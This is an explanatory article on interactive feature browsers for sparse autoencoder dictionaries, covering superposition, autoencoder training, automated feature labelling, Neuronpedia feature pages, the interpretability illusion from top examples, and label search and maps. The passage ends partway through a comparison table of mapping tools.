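# Interactive tools for browsing the concepts learned by neural networks

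## What a concept dictionary is and why people need tools to read it

Feature browsers are interactive tools for inspecting what a neural network has learned. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing long lists of numbers through a series of layers. Training sets the weights that govern each step, but it doesn't label what any of the numbers stand for. So a second program re-expresses the network's internal numbers as a large set of patterns, many of which match ideas that people have words for, such as a famous bridge, text in Arabic script, or a keyboard shortcut. A feature browser lets a person search these patterns, look at examples of them, plot them on a map, and turn one up or down to see whether the network behaves differently.

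### Activations and embeddings

A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) builds its browser around Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. This model has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers in each list, so a paragraph of a hundred tokens produces about six million numbers. Image networks also compute activations, for patches of the picture.

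An embedding is a single list of numbers, or vector, that a network produces for a whole text or image. Search engines compare embeddings to find documents on similar subjects.

One can picture either kind of vector as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions, and there is some evidence that the arrow's direction carries meaning. In a famous example using vectors for single words, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) generalises from such results to the assumption behind dictionary methods. The assumption is that each concept has its own direction, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each multiplied by the strength of its concept. The paper notes that this is a substantial claim about networks and could have been false.

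### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron is one of the network's hidden units, and its value is one number in the activation. If every concept had its own neuron, a dictionary would be unnecessary. Some neurons do respond to a single concept (image networks reliably develop neurons that detect curves), but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a neuron in the paper's own small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

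The leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by making each concept a direction spread over many neurons and letting these directions overlap slightly. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, explains that the architecture fixes the axes and training determines the directions, so the two need not line up.

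Overlapping concepts interfere with one another. Elhage and colleagues measured this by training toy networks to store five concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a concept present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each of its neighbours. This interference does little harm as long as concepts are rare, because neighbours are seldom present together and the network can filter out weak readings. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) expresses the condition as a chain of inequalities, in which the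 concepts active at one moment are far fewer than the neurons, and the neurons are far fewer than the concepts overall.

Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that toy networks prove little about large ones. But Bricken and colleagues found what looks like superposition in a tiny working language model. Using the dictionary method described below, they identified a direction for Arabic script with sizeable weights on 27 neurons. When they searched the model's 512 neurons for the same concept, only one neuron had any Arabic among its 20 strongest examples, and only one of those examples was Arabic.

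Superposition is probably not the whole story, though. Bricken and colleagues also trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules superposition out, and the neurons still came out polysemantic. Their explanation takes a single on-off neuron and four equally likely contexts, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires in one context only, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The muddled neuron predicts better, so training favours it. (In 2026 some researchers argued that neurons are readable without a dictionary after all.)

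### How a sparse autoencoder builds a dictionary

The usual tool for recovering the hidden directions is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that learns to rebuild activations or embeddings from a few entries of a large dictionary. Given an activation x, it computes:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The top line is the encoder. It multiplies x by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset, and applies a simple function f. In early designs, f was the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, z, is much longer than x. In the dictionaries that Li and colleagues used, x has 2,304 numbers and z has 16,384. The bottom line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the space of activations, and the decoder adds these directions up, weighted by the entries of z, to get x̂, its reconstruction of x. A feature is one entry of this dictionary.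 Its direction is a column of W_dec, and its strength on the current input is the matching number in z.

Turning 2,304 numbers into 16,384 has infinitely many solutions, so the training aim has to single out one kind. In the basic version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error and the right-hand term adds up the strengths of all the features. The constant λ sets how heavily sparsity counts. The network under study stays frozen throughout, and no human labels enter the process. Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activations in this way.

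For example, suppose a dictionary holds the two-dimensional directions a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). Both 3a + 4b and 5c reconstruct it exactly, but the sparsity penalty is 3 + 4 = 7 for the first and 5 for the second, so the penalty favours 5c. If a stood for "bridge", b for "San Francisco" and c for "Golden Gate Bridge", a user would see one specific landmark instead of two general ideas. Both descriptions would suit the text, and the arithmetic doesn't establish which one the network uses.

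The penalty also has a side effect. With λ = 1, the lowest total comes from giving c a strength of 4.5, because the error rises by only 0.25 while the penalty falls by 0.5. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a study from OpenAI, avoided this shrinkage with a top-k autoencoder:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

Here b_pre is another learned offset, and TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training then minimises reconstruction error alone, with no penalty. In the example, if the encoder measures the activation along the dictionary's own directions, with no offsets, the readings are 3 for a, 4 for b and 5 for c. Using all three would give (6, 8), twice the true activation, but with k = 1 only c is kept and the result is exactly (3, 4). *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) instead uses JumpReLU, which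 learns a threshold for each feature and sets any reading below it to zero, so the number of active features can vary from one token to the next.

The same method works on embeddings. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trained top-k autoencoders on embeddings of astronomy and computer science abstracts. With 6,144 features, 16 of them active at a time, the normalised error was about 0.21, where 0 would be a perfect copy. According to the paper's fitted curves, doubling the number of features removes only about 8 per cent of the remaining error.

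Very large dictionaries also miss some of what a network computes, so any browser built on one is incomplete. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstructions of a 16-million-feature autoencoder, the model's predictions dropped to the level the researchers would expect from a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute.

### How features get their labels

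Training produces each feature as a numbered direction with no name. One example is feature 31164353 in a dictionary that the AI company Anthropic built for its model Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) identified it as a Golden Gate Bridge feature from the passages that activated it. Those that activated it most strongly nearly all mentioned the bridge, while those that activated it more weakly included mentions of other bridges and monuments.

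Such passages, shown with the places where the feature fires, are called its activating examples. A language model now usually reads them. This approach dates to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), for which GPT-4 described every neuron in the older model GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues adapted it to SAE features in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). They ran 10 million tokens through the network and the autoencoder and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they picked 40 passages of 32 tokens, marked the active tokens, noted the strength of each activation, and asked a language model for a short description. One feature fired in phrases such as "forced to retreat" and "quickly circle back", and the model described it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often a return or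 reversal. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200.

The label depends on which passages are used to write it. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the strongest examples produces specific descriptions that don't fit the feature's weaker activations, while sampling evenly across all strengths can produce descriptions too broad to be useful. Passages of 32 tokens also hide any pattern that spans a longer stretch of text. Some features are easier to understand by their effect on the model's output than by the text that activates them. One had no simple description in terms of input, but increasing its activation made the model produce words related to reputation.

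In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) labelled 36,864 features of the small open model SmolLM2, basing each label on the 16 contexts that activated the feature most strongly. Their labels give a fair idea of what users see. One clearly describes references to keyboard keys and shortcuts. Another covers file extensions, abbreviations and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal", and seems to list the examples rather than name a concept they share. Because a label is a guess, researchers have devised label scores to grade it.

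### Too many features to read

In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen3 models that are near the low end of the current size range. The largest published dictionaries are hundreds of times bigger.

| Network | Features in one dictionary | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer language model with 512 neurons | 512 to 131,072 | Bricken and colleagues |
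| Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | Li and colleagues |
| SmolLM2 | 36,864 | Marcílio-Jr and Eler |
| Qwen3 1.7B | about 16,000 or 65,000 | He and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 | about 16,000 to 1 million | McDougall and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | Gao and colleagues |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | about 1, 4 or 34 million | Templeton and colleagues |

At one minute per feature, a reader would need about seven working weeks to get through the 16,384 features of a single Gemma 2 layer, and the model has 26 layers. The largest Claude dictionary would take about 280 working years. Much of that time would be wasted, since 65 per cent of its features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues reduced the share of such dead features to 7 per cent in their GPT-4 dictionary. Looking only at the features active in one piece of text helps, but can still leave many to read, because an average token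 activates up to 300 features in the Claude dictionaries.

Researchers first built browsers for image networks, which posed a smaller version of this problem. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) took one activation from each of a million images, arranged them on a plane with similar ones close together, and drew a synthetic picture for each patch to show what the network had detected there. OpenAI's *Microscope*, whose release InfoQ covered in April 2020, gave every neuron in eight vision networks a page that researchers could link to and discuss. Bricken and colleagues then applied the idea to SAE features, with a searchable interface that shows where each feature fires and what removing it changes.

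People use these tools to answer three questions. The first is what a particular feature means, which takes more than its label to answer. The second is which features exist, such as whether the dictionary has anything on deception or what takes up most of its space. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes 16,384 features from a Google model, many of which concern programming. The third is whether the network uses a feature at all. An autoencoder learns only from activations, so a feature could in principle reflect a pattern in the text that has no effect on the network's output. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether networks are really made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

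## Evidence from activating examples: how a feature page works

A feature's label is only a few words long, so a user who wants to check it has to look at the data behind it. Feature browsers collect this data on feature pages, one for each feature. Most of it comes from running a large sample of text through the network and recording where the feature activates, so a page mainly shows which inputs activate the feature. A few panels also give a rough idea of how the feature affects the output.

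The basic layout dates from 2023, when Bricken and colleagues published pages for the dictionaries of their one-layer language model. The page for their Arabic-script feature (A/1/3450) is worth reading closely because the researchers checked almost everything on it.

### Reading one page from top to bottom

The largest panel shows the activating examples, with the tokens where the feature fires highlighted in orange. The strongest examples for A/1/3450 are in Arabic script, which Farsi and Urdu also use. Top examples suggest a meaning within seconds, but they are a tiny and unusual part of what a feature responds to. For example, feature 2095 in a dictionary for layer 2 of Gemma 2 2B fires on 0.048 per cent of tokens. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts feature pages for many models, builds its pages for this dictionary from 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 4.7 million tokens.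 The feature therefore fires roughly 2,300 times, and a list of 20 top examples would cover less than 1 per cent of those.

Anthropic's page therefore also shows passages from weaker ranges of activation. Nobody has to read them all to check for Arabic, because the script has its own blocks of character codes and a program can estimate how likely each token is to be Arabic. By this test, Arabic makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens and 81 per cent of the tokens on which A/1/3450 fires. The share is 98 per cent where the feature's activation is above 5, and 25 per cent where it is barely active. Even 25 per cent is about 190 times the base rate, so a weak activation is still some evidence of Arabic. But someone who read only the top passages would overestimate how specific the feature is to Arabic.

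An activation histogram shows how often the feature fires at each strength. Bricken and colleagues split theirs by the Arabic score, which shows that some of the weak activations are on text that isn't Arabic. They also weighted each activation by its strength, because stronger activations change the model's output more, and found that most of the feature's total activation comes from Arabic text. The link between strength and effect on the output is nearly exact in a one-layer model, but researchers have only heuristic arguments for it in deeper models. An ordinary histogram has no such breakdown, because few concepts have a test as simple as checking for a block of character codes. It shows how much of the feature's activity is weaker than in the displayed passages, but not what text that activity occurs on.

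Next to the histogram, most pages give the feature's density, the share of tokens on which it fires. A very low density is a warning sign. Of the 4,096 features in this dictionary, 168 never fired in 100 million examples, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. A page built from 4.7 million tokens would show one of those 292 firing about five times at most. Bricken and colleagues could interpret almost none of the very rare features, and they suspect that training the autoencoder creates them. Features with high densities can be just as unhelpful. One Gemma 3 27B feature on Neuronpedia fires on 4.8 per cent of tokens. It has no label, and the output tokens it raises most are "and" and "the".

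Those output tokens come from a separate calculation. A language model finishes by computing a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and it turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. To estimate a feature's effect on the scores, a browser multiplies the feature's direction d by the network's output matrix W_U, which has one row per token:

w = W_U d

When the feature fires at strength z, the logit of token t changes by roughly z × w_t. Adding 1 to a logit multiplies that token's odds against an unaffected token by about 2.7. Only differences between logits matter, so Bricken and colleagues shift each feature's weights until their median is zero. (In their model, the direction also has to pass through another weight matrix and an approximation of the network's normalisation step before it reaches the output matrix.)

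For A/1/3450, most tokens have weights near zero, and a small separate group far to the right consists of Arabic characters and the fragments the model combines to form them. This is useful evidence that the network uses the feature, because the autoencoder's training did not involve the output weights. Bricken and colleagues list three reasons the feature's effect could still be smaller than it appears in the panel. The weights could be too small to matter at realistic strengths, the feature could fire only where other features have already made those tokens very unlikely, or the approximation of the normalisation step could be poor. To check, they set the feature to zero and ran the rest of the model. This made the Arabic tokens harder to predict and a full stop easier. The page marks such changes with coloured underlines.

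The output panel needs more caution in deeper networks, because the simple formula skips every layer between the feature and the output. For a layer 2 feature in Gemma 2 2B, that is more than twenty layers. The result is sometimes clear anyway, as with feature 5873 from this layer on Neuronpedia, which has bullet-point characters at the top of its list, with weights of 2.86 and 2.33. The list for feature 2095 has "W" at 0.58, followed by "Skocz" and "all", with no obvious theme. The formula uses only the weights, so it produces a list even for a feature that never fires. Another Neuronpedia page reports a density of 0.000 per cent and no known activations, yet it lists raised tokens such as "AnchorStyles" and "BorderRadius". Both are names from programming, which a user could easily take for a theme.

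Correlated neurons help check that the dictionary hasn't simply rediscovered a neuron. Across about 40 million examples, the neuron most correlated with A/1/3450 is number 489, which responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Arabic accounts for only a small part of its activity. The same neuron is the closest match for the dictionary's Hebrew feature, with a correlation of only 0.1. Templeton and colleagues ran this check on a random subset of features from Claude 3 Sonnet. For 82 per cent of them, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3. A low correlation shows that the feature isn't just a neuron, but it doesn't show that the feature means anything, since an arbitrary direction would usually lack a matching neuron too.

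Neuronpedia puts the label near the top of the page, with the name of the model that wrote it. A feature can have several labels. For feature 26 in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, Neuronpedia shows "mentions of blog posts" from GPT-3.5 Turbo and "references to blog posts and related content" from GPT-4o mini. This agreement is mildly reassuring, though both labels may be based on much the same examples. A label can also seem inconsistent with the other panels. Neuronpedia describes feature 8908 in the Gemma layer as "negative values associated with data attributes or toggles", but the tokens that the feature lowers most are old spellings with a long s, such as "Houſe" and "myſelf". Those two panels aren't enough to tell whether the label is wrong, the output list is noise from a calculation that skips most of the network, or the feature responds to one thing and affects another.

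### What a page about one feature leaves out

Activating examples are passages where a feature fires, so they can't show where it should have fired but didn't. They help a reader judge the feature's specificity (whether the concept is present when the feature is on) but not its sensitivity (whether the feature is on when the concept is present). Feature A/1/3450 scores well on specificity when it fires strongly, but in a random sample of text it missed five occurrences of the Arabic prefix "al-" ("the").

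Bricken and colleagues explained the gap with a second interface, which shows every feature active on a given piece of text. Another Arabic feature, A/1/3134, was firing at exactly those five places. The tokenizer also often splits an Arabic character into two tokens, and two more features fire on these, A/1/3399 on the first and A/1/3450 on the last. So "the Arabic feature" is one of several, which can't be seen from its top examples.

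Correlating a feature's activity with the computer test for its concept is one measure of specificity and sensitivity together. The correlation is 0.74 for A/1/3450, but it also depends on how good the test is. A feature for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits, reaches only 0.38, and the researchers mostly blame their test, which also accepts hexadecimal strings that have their own feature. For a DNA feature, they looked at a grid of cases where the feature and the test disagreed. In all but two, the feature was right and the test had failed on something trivial, such as a space between groups of letters.

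A feature-centred view shows the text that activates one feature, which helps a user decide what the feature means. To see what is going on in a particular passage, a user needs a prompt-centred view, which ranks the features active on that passage. The user then has to rely on labels or open many feature pages to make sense of the ranking.

### From Anthropic's browser to public software

Bricken and colleagues published feature pages for 90 dictionaries, along with the view of all active features for 25 sample texts. Anthropic's 2024 browser for Claude 3 Sonnet also emphasized examples. Templeton and colleagues showed passages from the 20 inputs that activated each feature most strongly, and readers could click the feature's number to open a larger random sample.

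These browsers covered only Anthropic's own dictionaries. McDougall (2024), in *SAE Visualizer*, released a free library, sae_vis, that reproduces the design for other models. Its announcement, *SAE-VIS*, describes a feature-centred view, which follows Anthropic's layout, and a prompt-centred view, in which a user enters text, picks a token and a measure, and gets a list of the highest-scoring features. Later versions added a table of correlations between features. They also let the user point at a token to see how much removing the feature changes that token's predicted probability. McDougall has since stopped actively maintaining the library.

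*SAEDashboard* (Decode Research, 2024) began as a copy of sae_vis and adapts it to produce pages in bulk by processing features in batches. It can write its results in the format that Neuronpedia uses. It also handles cross-layer transcoders, a relative of the SAE that spans several layers of a network. The pages most people now see therefore derive quite directly from Anthropic's 2023 pages, which explains why the panels look so similar across sites.

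### Neuronpedia in late 2026

Neuronpedia started in summer 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. Its creator, Lin (2025), writes in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that an early version was a game in which players wrote explanations of neurons. The game collected more than 10,000 explanations, and half scored higher than GPT-4's. Lin closed it in early 2024 because it served only one research question, and turned the site into a host for other people's feature dictionaries.

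Since the open-source release on 31 March 2025, anyone has been able to run a private or public copy with their own model and data, or replace individual parts, such as the server that runs the models. Lin also published the site's data, which totals more than 4 terabytes and covers 11 models. It includes over 60 million features and other vectors, over 50 million explanations and over 3 billion activations. Export tools let researchers share their own dictionaries in the same format, so others can load them into a local copy.

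By late 2026, Neuronpedia listed 40 models and more than 5 terabytes of data. The models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba, the research group EleutherAI and individual researchers have supplied dictionaries. The leading closed models are missing because building these pages requires access to a model's activations.

Visitors can search more than 50 million features and other vectors, either by the meaning of their labels or by entering text and seeing which ones fire. They can test a feature on their own sentences, steer a model with it, leave comments, collect features in lists, and embed a live feature page in another website. Programs can do the same things through an interface that opened in March 2024. In an early forum comment, Bloom, a researcher who helped direct the project, passed on a way to get the data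 behind any feature page by adding a short prefix to its address, and asked people not to use it for mass downloads. Bulk exports are now available for that purpose.

*Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) announced a new labelling method that gives the labelling model a feature's top output tokens along with its activating examples. Lin reports that the method produces shorter labels and is better at recognising features that mainly promote a particular next token. The activating examples for such features can seem to have no common pattern, because many different contexts can precede the same word.

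Much of what the site added in 2026 goes beyond SAE features. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, the site's blog, announced these additions:

| Date in 2026 | Main additions |
|---|---|
| January | Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries; Assistant Axis, for monitoring and stabilising a model's character |
| April | Circuit tracing with attention; pages for a weight-sparse model; Interpretability Explorer |
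| May | Natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text |
| June | HeadVis, a browser for over 36,000 attention heads in 37 models |
| July | Jacobian Lens, from Anthropic |
| August | interp-engine, faster software for running interpretability tools |
| October | An improved Jacobian Lens; Drift Calibrator, with the MIT Media Lab |

*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes feature pages for an OpenAI model that handles only Python code and has most of its connections set to zero. In this model, negative values carry meaning as well as positive ones, so each page shows the two extremes side by side with separate labels. One neuron has the keyword "for" at its positive end and the function "sorted" at its negative end, so a page showing only the highest activations would miss "sorted". The post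 also covers a community tool for comparing two feature pages side by side, such as one for a feature from the base version of Gemma 3 4B and one for a feature from the version trained to follow instructions.

### How top examples can mislead

Researchers knew before SAEs became popular that top examples could produce convincing but false interpretations. The classic demonstration is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021). BERT is a language model from 2018 whose final layer produces 768 numbers for a whole sentence, and the researchers treated each number as a neuron. They ran the model on 624,712 sentences from four datasets (Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels) and ranked each dataset's sentences separately by how strongly they activated a given neuron.

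Three lists of top sentences for neuron 221 each look like clear evidence for a concept, but each list suggests a different one. The Quora sentences ask about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. The sentences from one of the Wikipedia sets open with a date and recount an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the sentences from novels, characters pull things out of briefcases, pockets and coats.

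To find out how common this was, the team annotated sets of ten sentences for 25 randomly chosen neurons, 33 random directions and 29 random draws. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which dataset it came from but not whether the sentences were top examples. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons and in only 14 per cent of the random draws, so the patterns were mostly real properties of the sentences. But the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets, and random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did, in 82 per cent of sets. This last result is perhaps the most damaging for anyone who relies on top examples, because it shows that a direction's top examples can share a clear pattern even when there is no reason to think the model uses that direction.

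Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect to several causes. The datasets occupy different regions of BERT's embedding space, so the sentences farthest along a given direction are of a different kind in each dataset. Similar sentences also lie close together, so those at the edge tend to resemble one another. The researchers tested this by comparing how similar the top sentences were to each other with how similar they were to their nearest neighbours. The overlap score, where 1 means complete overlap, averaged 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one. The difference is statistically clear, but both scores are very small, so closeness may be only part of the explanation.

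A few outliers also recur often. In the Quora data, the most unusual 1 per cent of sentences supplied 48 per cent of all top activations, although removing them did not eliminate the illusion. Annotators also varied a good deal in how readily they saw patterns, with one finding 0.56 patterns per direction and another finding 1.6.

The paper still found that some of BERT's directions have a stable meaning, though most of the patterns visible in one dataset don't appear in the others. The team sorted sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether the frequency of particular words rose or fell steadily from band to band. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron and word pairs, against 1.7 per cent expected by chance. It happened in all four datasets for 1.9 per cent of pairs, far more than chance would produce in all four.

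### Does the problem affect SAE features?

The sparsity of SAE features should help, because a feature is at zero on most text and may not fire at all on an unsuitable dataset. A BERT neuron, by contrast, has some value for every sentence, so every dataset produces top-ranked examples. However, a direct repeat of the four-dataset experiment on SAE features is hard to find. The closest evidence concerns the other half of the problem, which is whether an interpretation based on strong activations holds for weaker ones.

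Bricken and colleagues designed a study around this worry because they thought their earlier work had paid too much attention to top examples. Many neurons had seemed to have one meaning in their top examples but turned out to have several at lower activations. The researchers divided each feature's or neuron's range of activation into 11 equal intervals. One of them scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score for a feature interval was 12 out of 14, a good result for the dictionary. Intervals of stronger activation fitted the interpretations better than weaker ones, which the researchers say could happen if a learned direction is slightly off from the ideal one.

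Templeton and colleagues found the same pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet. They had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 activations for each of four features matched the feature's proposed meaning. The match was very good for strong activations and got worse as they weakened. The team chose features that were easy to interpret, so typical features may do worse. Weak activations often fit a looser version of the concept rather than a different one, as with the bridge feature that responds weakly to other landmarks. The weak examples for a transit infrastructure feature were less closely related. Its strong examples concern trains, tunnels and ferries, while its weak ones include mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

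There are several possible reasons for this. Activation strength may reflect the network's confidence that a concept is present, or it may separate central cases from related ones. The autoencoder may have failed to separate two features, or other features may be interfering. The interpretation may also be slightly wrong in a way that shows only in weak examples. Templeton and colleagues aren't too concerned about very weak activations, which they don't expect to be especially meaningful, and they note that setting these to zero can make features more specific with little loss in reconstruction quality. That seems reasonable for predicting what a model will do, but it is less reassuring for someone who uses a feature to find every document on a subject, because they have to choose a cut-off.

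Dataset problems persist too. Lin and colleagues first built the pages for OpenAI's Python model from ordinary Python files, whose comments, variable names and text strings contained words the model had never been trained on, and the top activations made no sense. When the team simplified the files, the pages for the same network became much more readable. This time the wrong dataset produced confusion, which is easier to notice than a false pattern.

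### Checks that a browser can offer

Sampling from the whole range of activation is the simplest protection, and both Anthropic browsers support it. It addresses drift at lower strengths but not the limits of a narrow dataset, since every sample still comes from that dataset. Using a broader collection of text can help with this. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), a study of neurons that promote a particular next token, used the Pile, a public collection that combines many smaller datasets. Every set of top examples in the study came from at least two of these datasets, so a consistent pattern is less likely to be a quirk of one source. The paper acknowledges that a neuron could still reach its maximum only in certain contexts, such as ordinary prose, and leaves weaker activations for future work.

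Live testing lets a user try a feature on new text, which can rule out interpretations that fit the stored examples. Templeton and colleagues tested a feature that fired on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a short Python program. It also fired on the same bug in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It did not fire on the misspelling in an English sentence, which ruled out a general typo detector. They then tried division by zero and invalid input to a function, neither of which involves a typo, and the feature fired on both. They concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code.

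The same approach gives a rough check on sensitivity, which Templeton and colleagues found difficult to measure properly. They took the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. In every language, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. The result is impressive for an autoencoder, but it covers only one easily named landmark. Fair test sentences are much harder to write for an abstract feature, because writers choose what to include based on their own idea of the concept.

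Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on a second dataset, which takes more work. Neuronpedia's pages name their source, but the Gemma 2 2B pages list the same edition of the Pile as the Gemma 3 27B page discussed above, so comparing the two would not be an independent check. Users can paste in sentences from elsewhere, but only a few at a time. *SAEDashboard* lets whoever runs it choose the text, so a researcher with the model and the dictionary could build two pages for the same feature, one from Wikipedia and one from novels, and see whether they support the same label.

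## Evidence from arrangement: search, clusters and maps

Most users of a feature browser start from a concept or want to know what a dictionary contains, so they don't yet know which feature page to open. Search gives them a short list of features for a phrase, and maps place similar features near one another. Both often rely on the features' labels, so labelling mistakes affect what users find.

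### Searching the labels

A search for exact words would miss labels that use a synonym, so Neuronpedia and ConceptViz compare meanings. An embedding model turns every label into a vector and does the same to the user's query. The browser then ranks the labels by cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The score is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

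Many queries are ambiguous. "Interest" could refer to a loan, a hobby or someone's attention. Li and colleagues designed ConceptViz to help users word their queries. It plots the similarity scores of the 2,000 best matches, and GPT-4o suggests a more specific query. For "plant", GPT-4o suggested adding cultivation and agriculture, which produced more close matches. But having more close matches doesn't prove the new query is better. It began "words related to", much as many labels begin "references to", and this similar wording may partly explain its higher scores.

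The user also has to choose a layer, because each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers has its own dictionary of 16,384 features. ConceptViz searches all 425,984 labels at once and counts how many of the best 10, 100 and 1,000 matches come from each layer. It ranks the layers by each count and averages the three ranks, so a layer that comes first, fourth and seventh scores 4. It needs the longer lists because the top 10 matches can come from at most ten layers, which leaves at least 16 tied on zero.

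This ranking shows where the labels best match the query, which may not be where the network best represents the concept. Suppose the labelling model describes early features by the words that trigger them and later features in more abstract terms. A one-word query would then rank the early layers higher even if the later ones represented the concept just as well.

A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret because the dictionary may lack the feature or may have it under a poor label. Users can find features without relying on labels in a prompt-centred view, and ConceptViz includes a simple one for selected tokens.

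Anthropic's researchers used a similar method to check how complete their Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries were. They entered a phrase naming a concept, took the five features that fired most strongly on its last token, and had a person judge whether any of the features' labels specifically described the concept. Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them, even in the 34-million-feature dictionary.

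### Maps of directions and maps of labels

Search only finds what the user thinks to ask for, whereas a map can show the rest of the dictionary. A map can arrange features by their directions, which come from the autoencoder's decoder, or by embeddings of their text labels. In the first case, two features are close if they add similar vectors to the network's activations. In the second, they are close if the labelling model described them in similar words.

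The two kinds of map can look alike, but they support different conclusions. A map of directions is arranged without using the labels, so if neighbours have related labels, this is evidence that the geometry is meaningful and that the labels are roughly right. A map of labels puts related labels together by construction, so a cluster about food shows only that the labelling model produced many food-related labels. Such a map could still be a good index to the dictionary, but it provides little evidence of how the network organises its concepts.

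Anthropic's researchers examined a few neighbourhoods of feature directions in Claude 3 Sonnet. The features nearest to the Golden Gate Bridge feature included other San Francisco landmarks, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and tourist attractions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still. Around an immunology feature, the researchers found separate groups for weakened immune systems, particular diseases and vaccines, with legal and social immunity well apart from the rest. The neighbourhood of an "inner conflict" feature had themes but no clean clusters. The team chose these examples, so they don't show how orderly a typical neighbourhood is, but the labels didn't affect which features were close.

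Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (2024) presented an interactive map of features from one intermediate layer of a much larger open model. Goodfire, an interpretability company, had trained the dictionary on internet chat data. The map has clusters for biomedical knowledge, physics, programming, and the sounds and letters of words. Another cluster contains several kinds of name-related features, such as placeholders, citations and name prefixes.

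Features for special formatting tokens, and for text repeated in every chat such as the model's knowledge cutoff date, appear as isolated points or small groups. Goodfire suggests that these features may have unusually large magnitudes, or that the network and the autoencoder may have memorised the repeated text. The magnitude explanation implies that the map is built from the feature vectors rather than their labels, because a feature's magnitude does not affect the wording of its label. It also requires a distance measure that depends on vector length, unlike cosine similarity.

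In February 2026 Goodfire added a notice that it had deprecated the demo interface and the programming interface for these features. The map was originally meant to help people find features to use through that programming interface, so it has lost most of its value as a working tool.

Three research tools extend the idea of a map. Two of them, ConceptViz and Concept Explorer (built by Marcílio-Jr and Eler for SmolLM2), map the embeddings of feature labels. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents the third, SAE Semantic Explorer, which uses labels to select features but arranges them by their directions.

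| Tool | Features available | What it places | Display |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptViz | 16,384 per layer of Gemma 2 2B | Label embeddings | UMAP with clusters |
| Concept Explorer | 36,864 from one layer of SmolLM2 | Label embeddings | HUMAP, in several levels |
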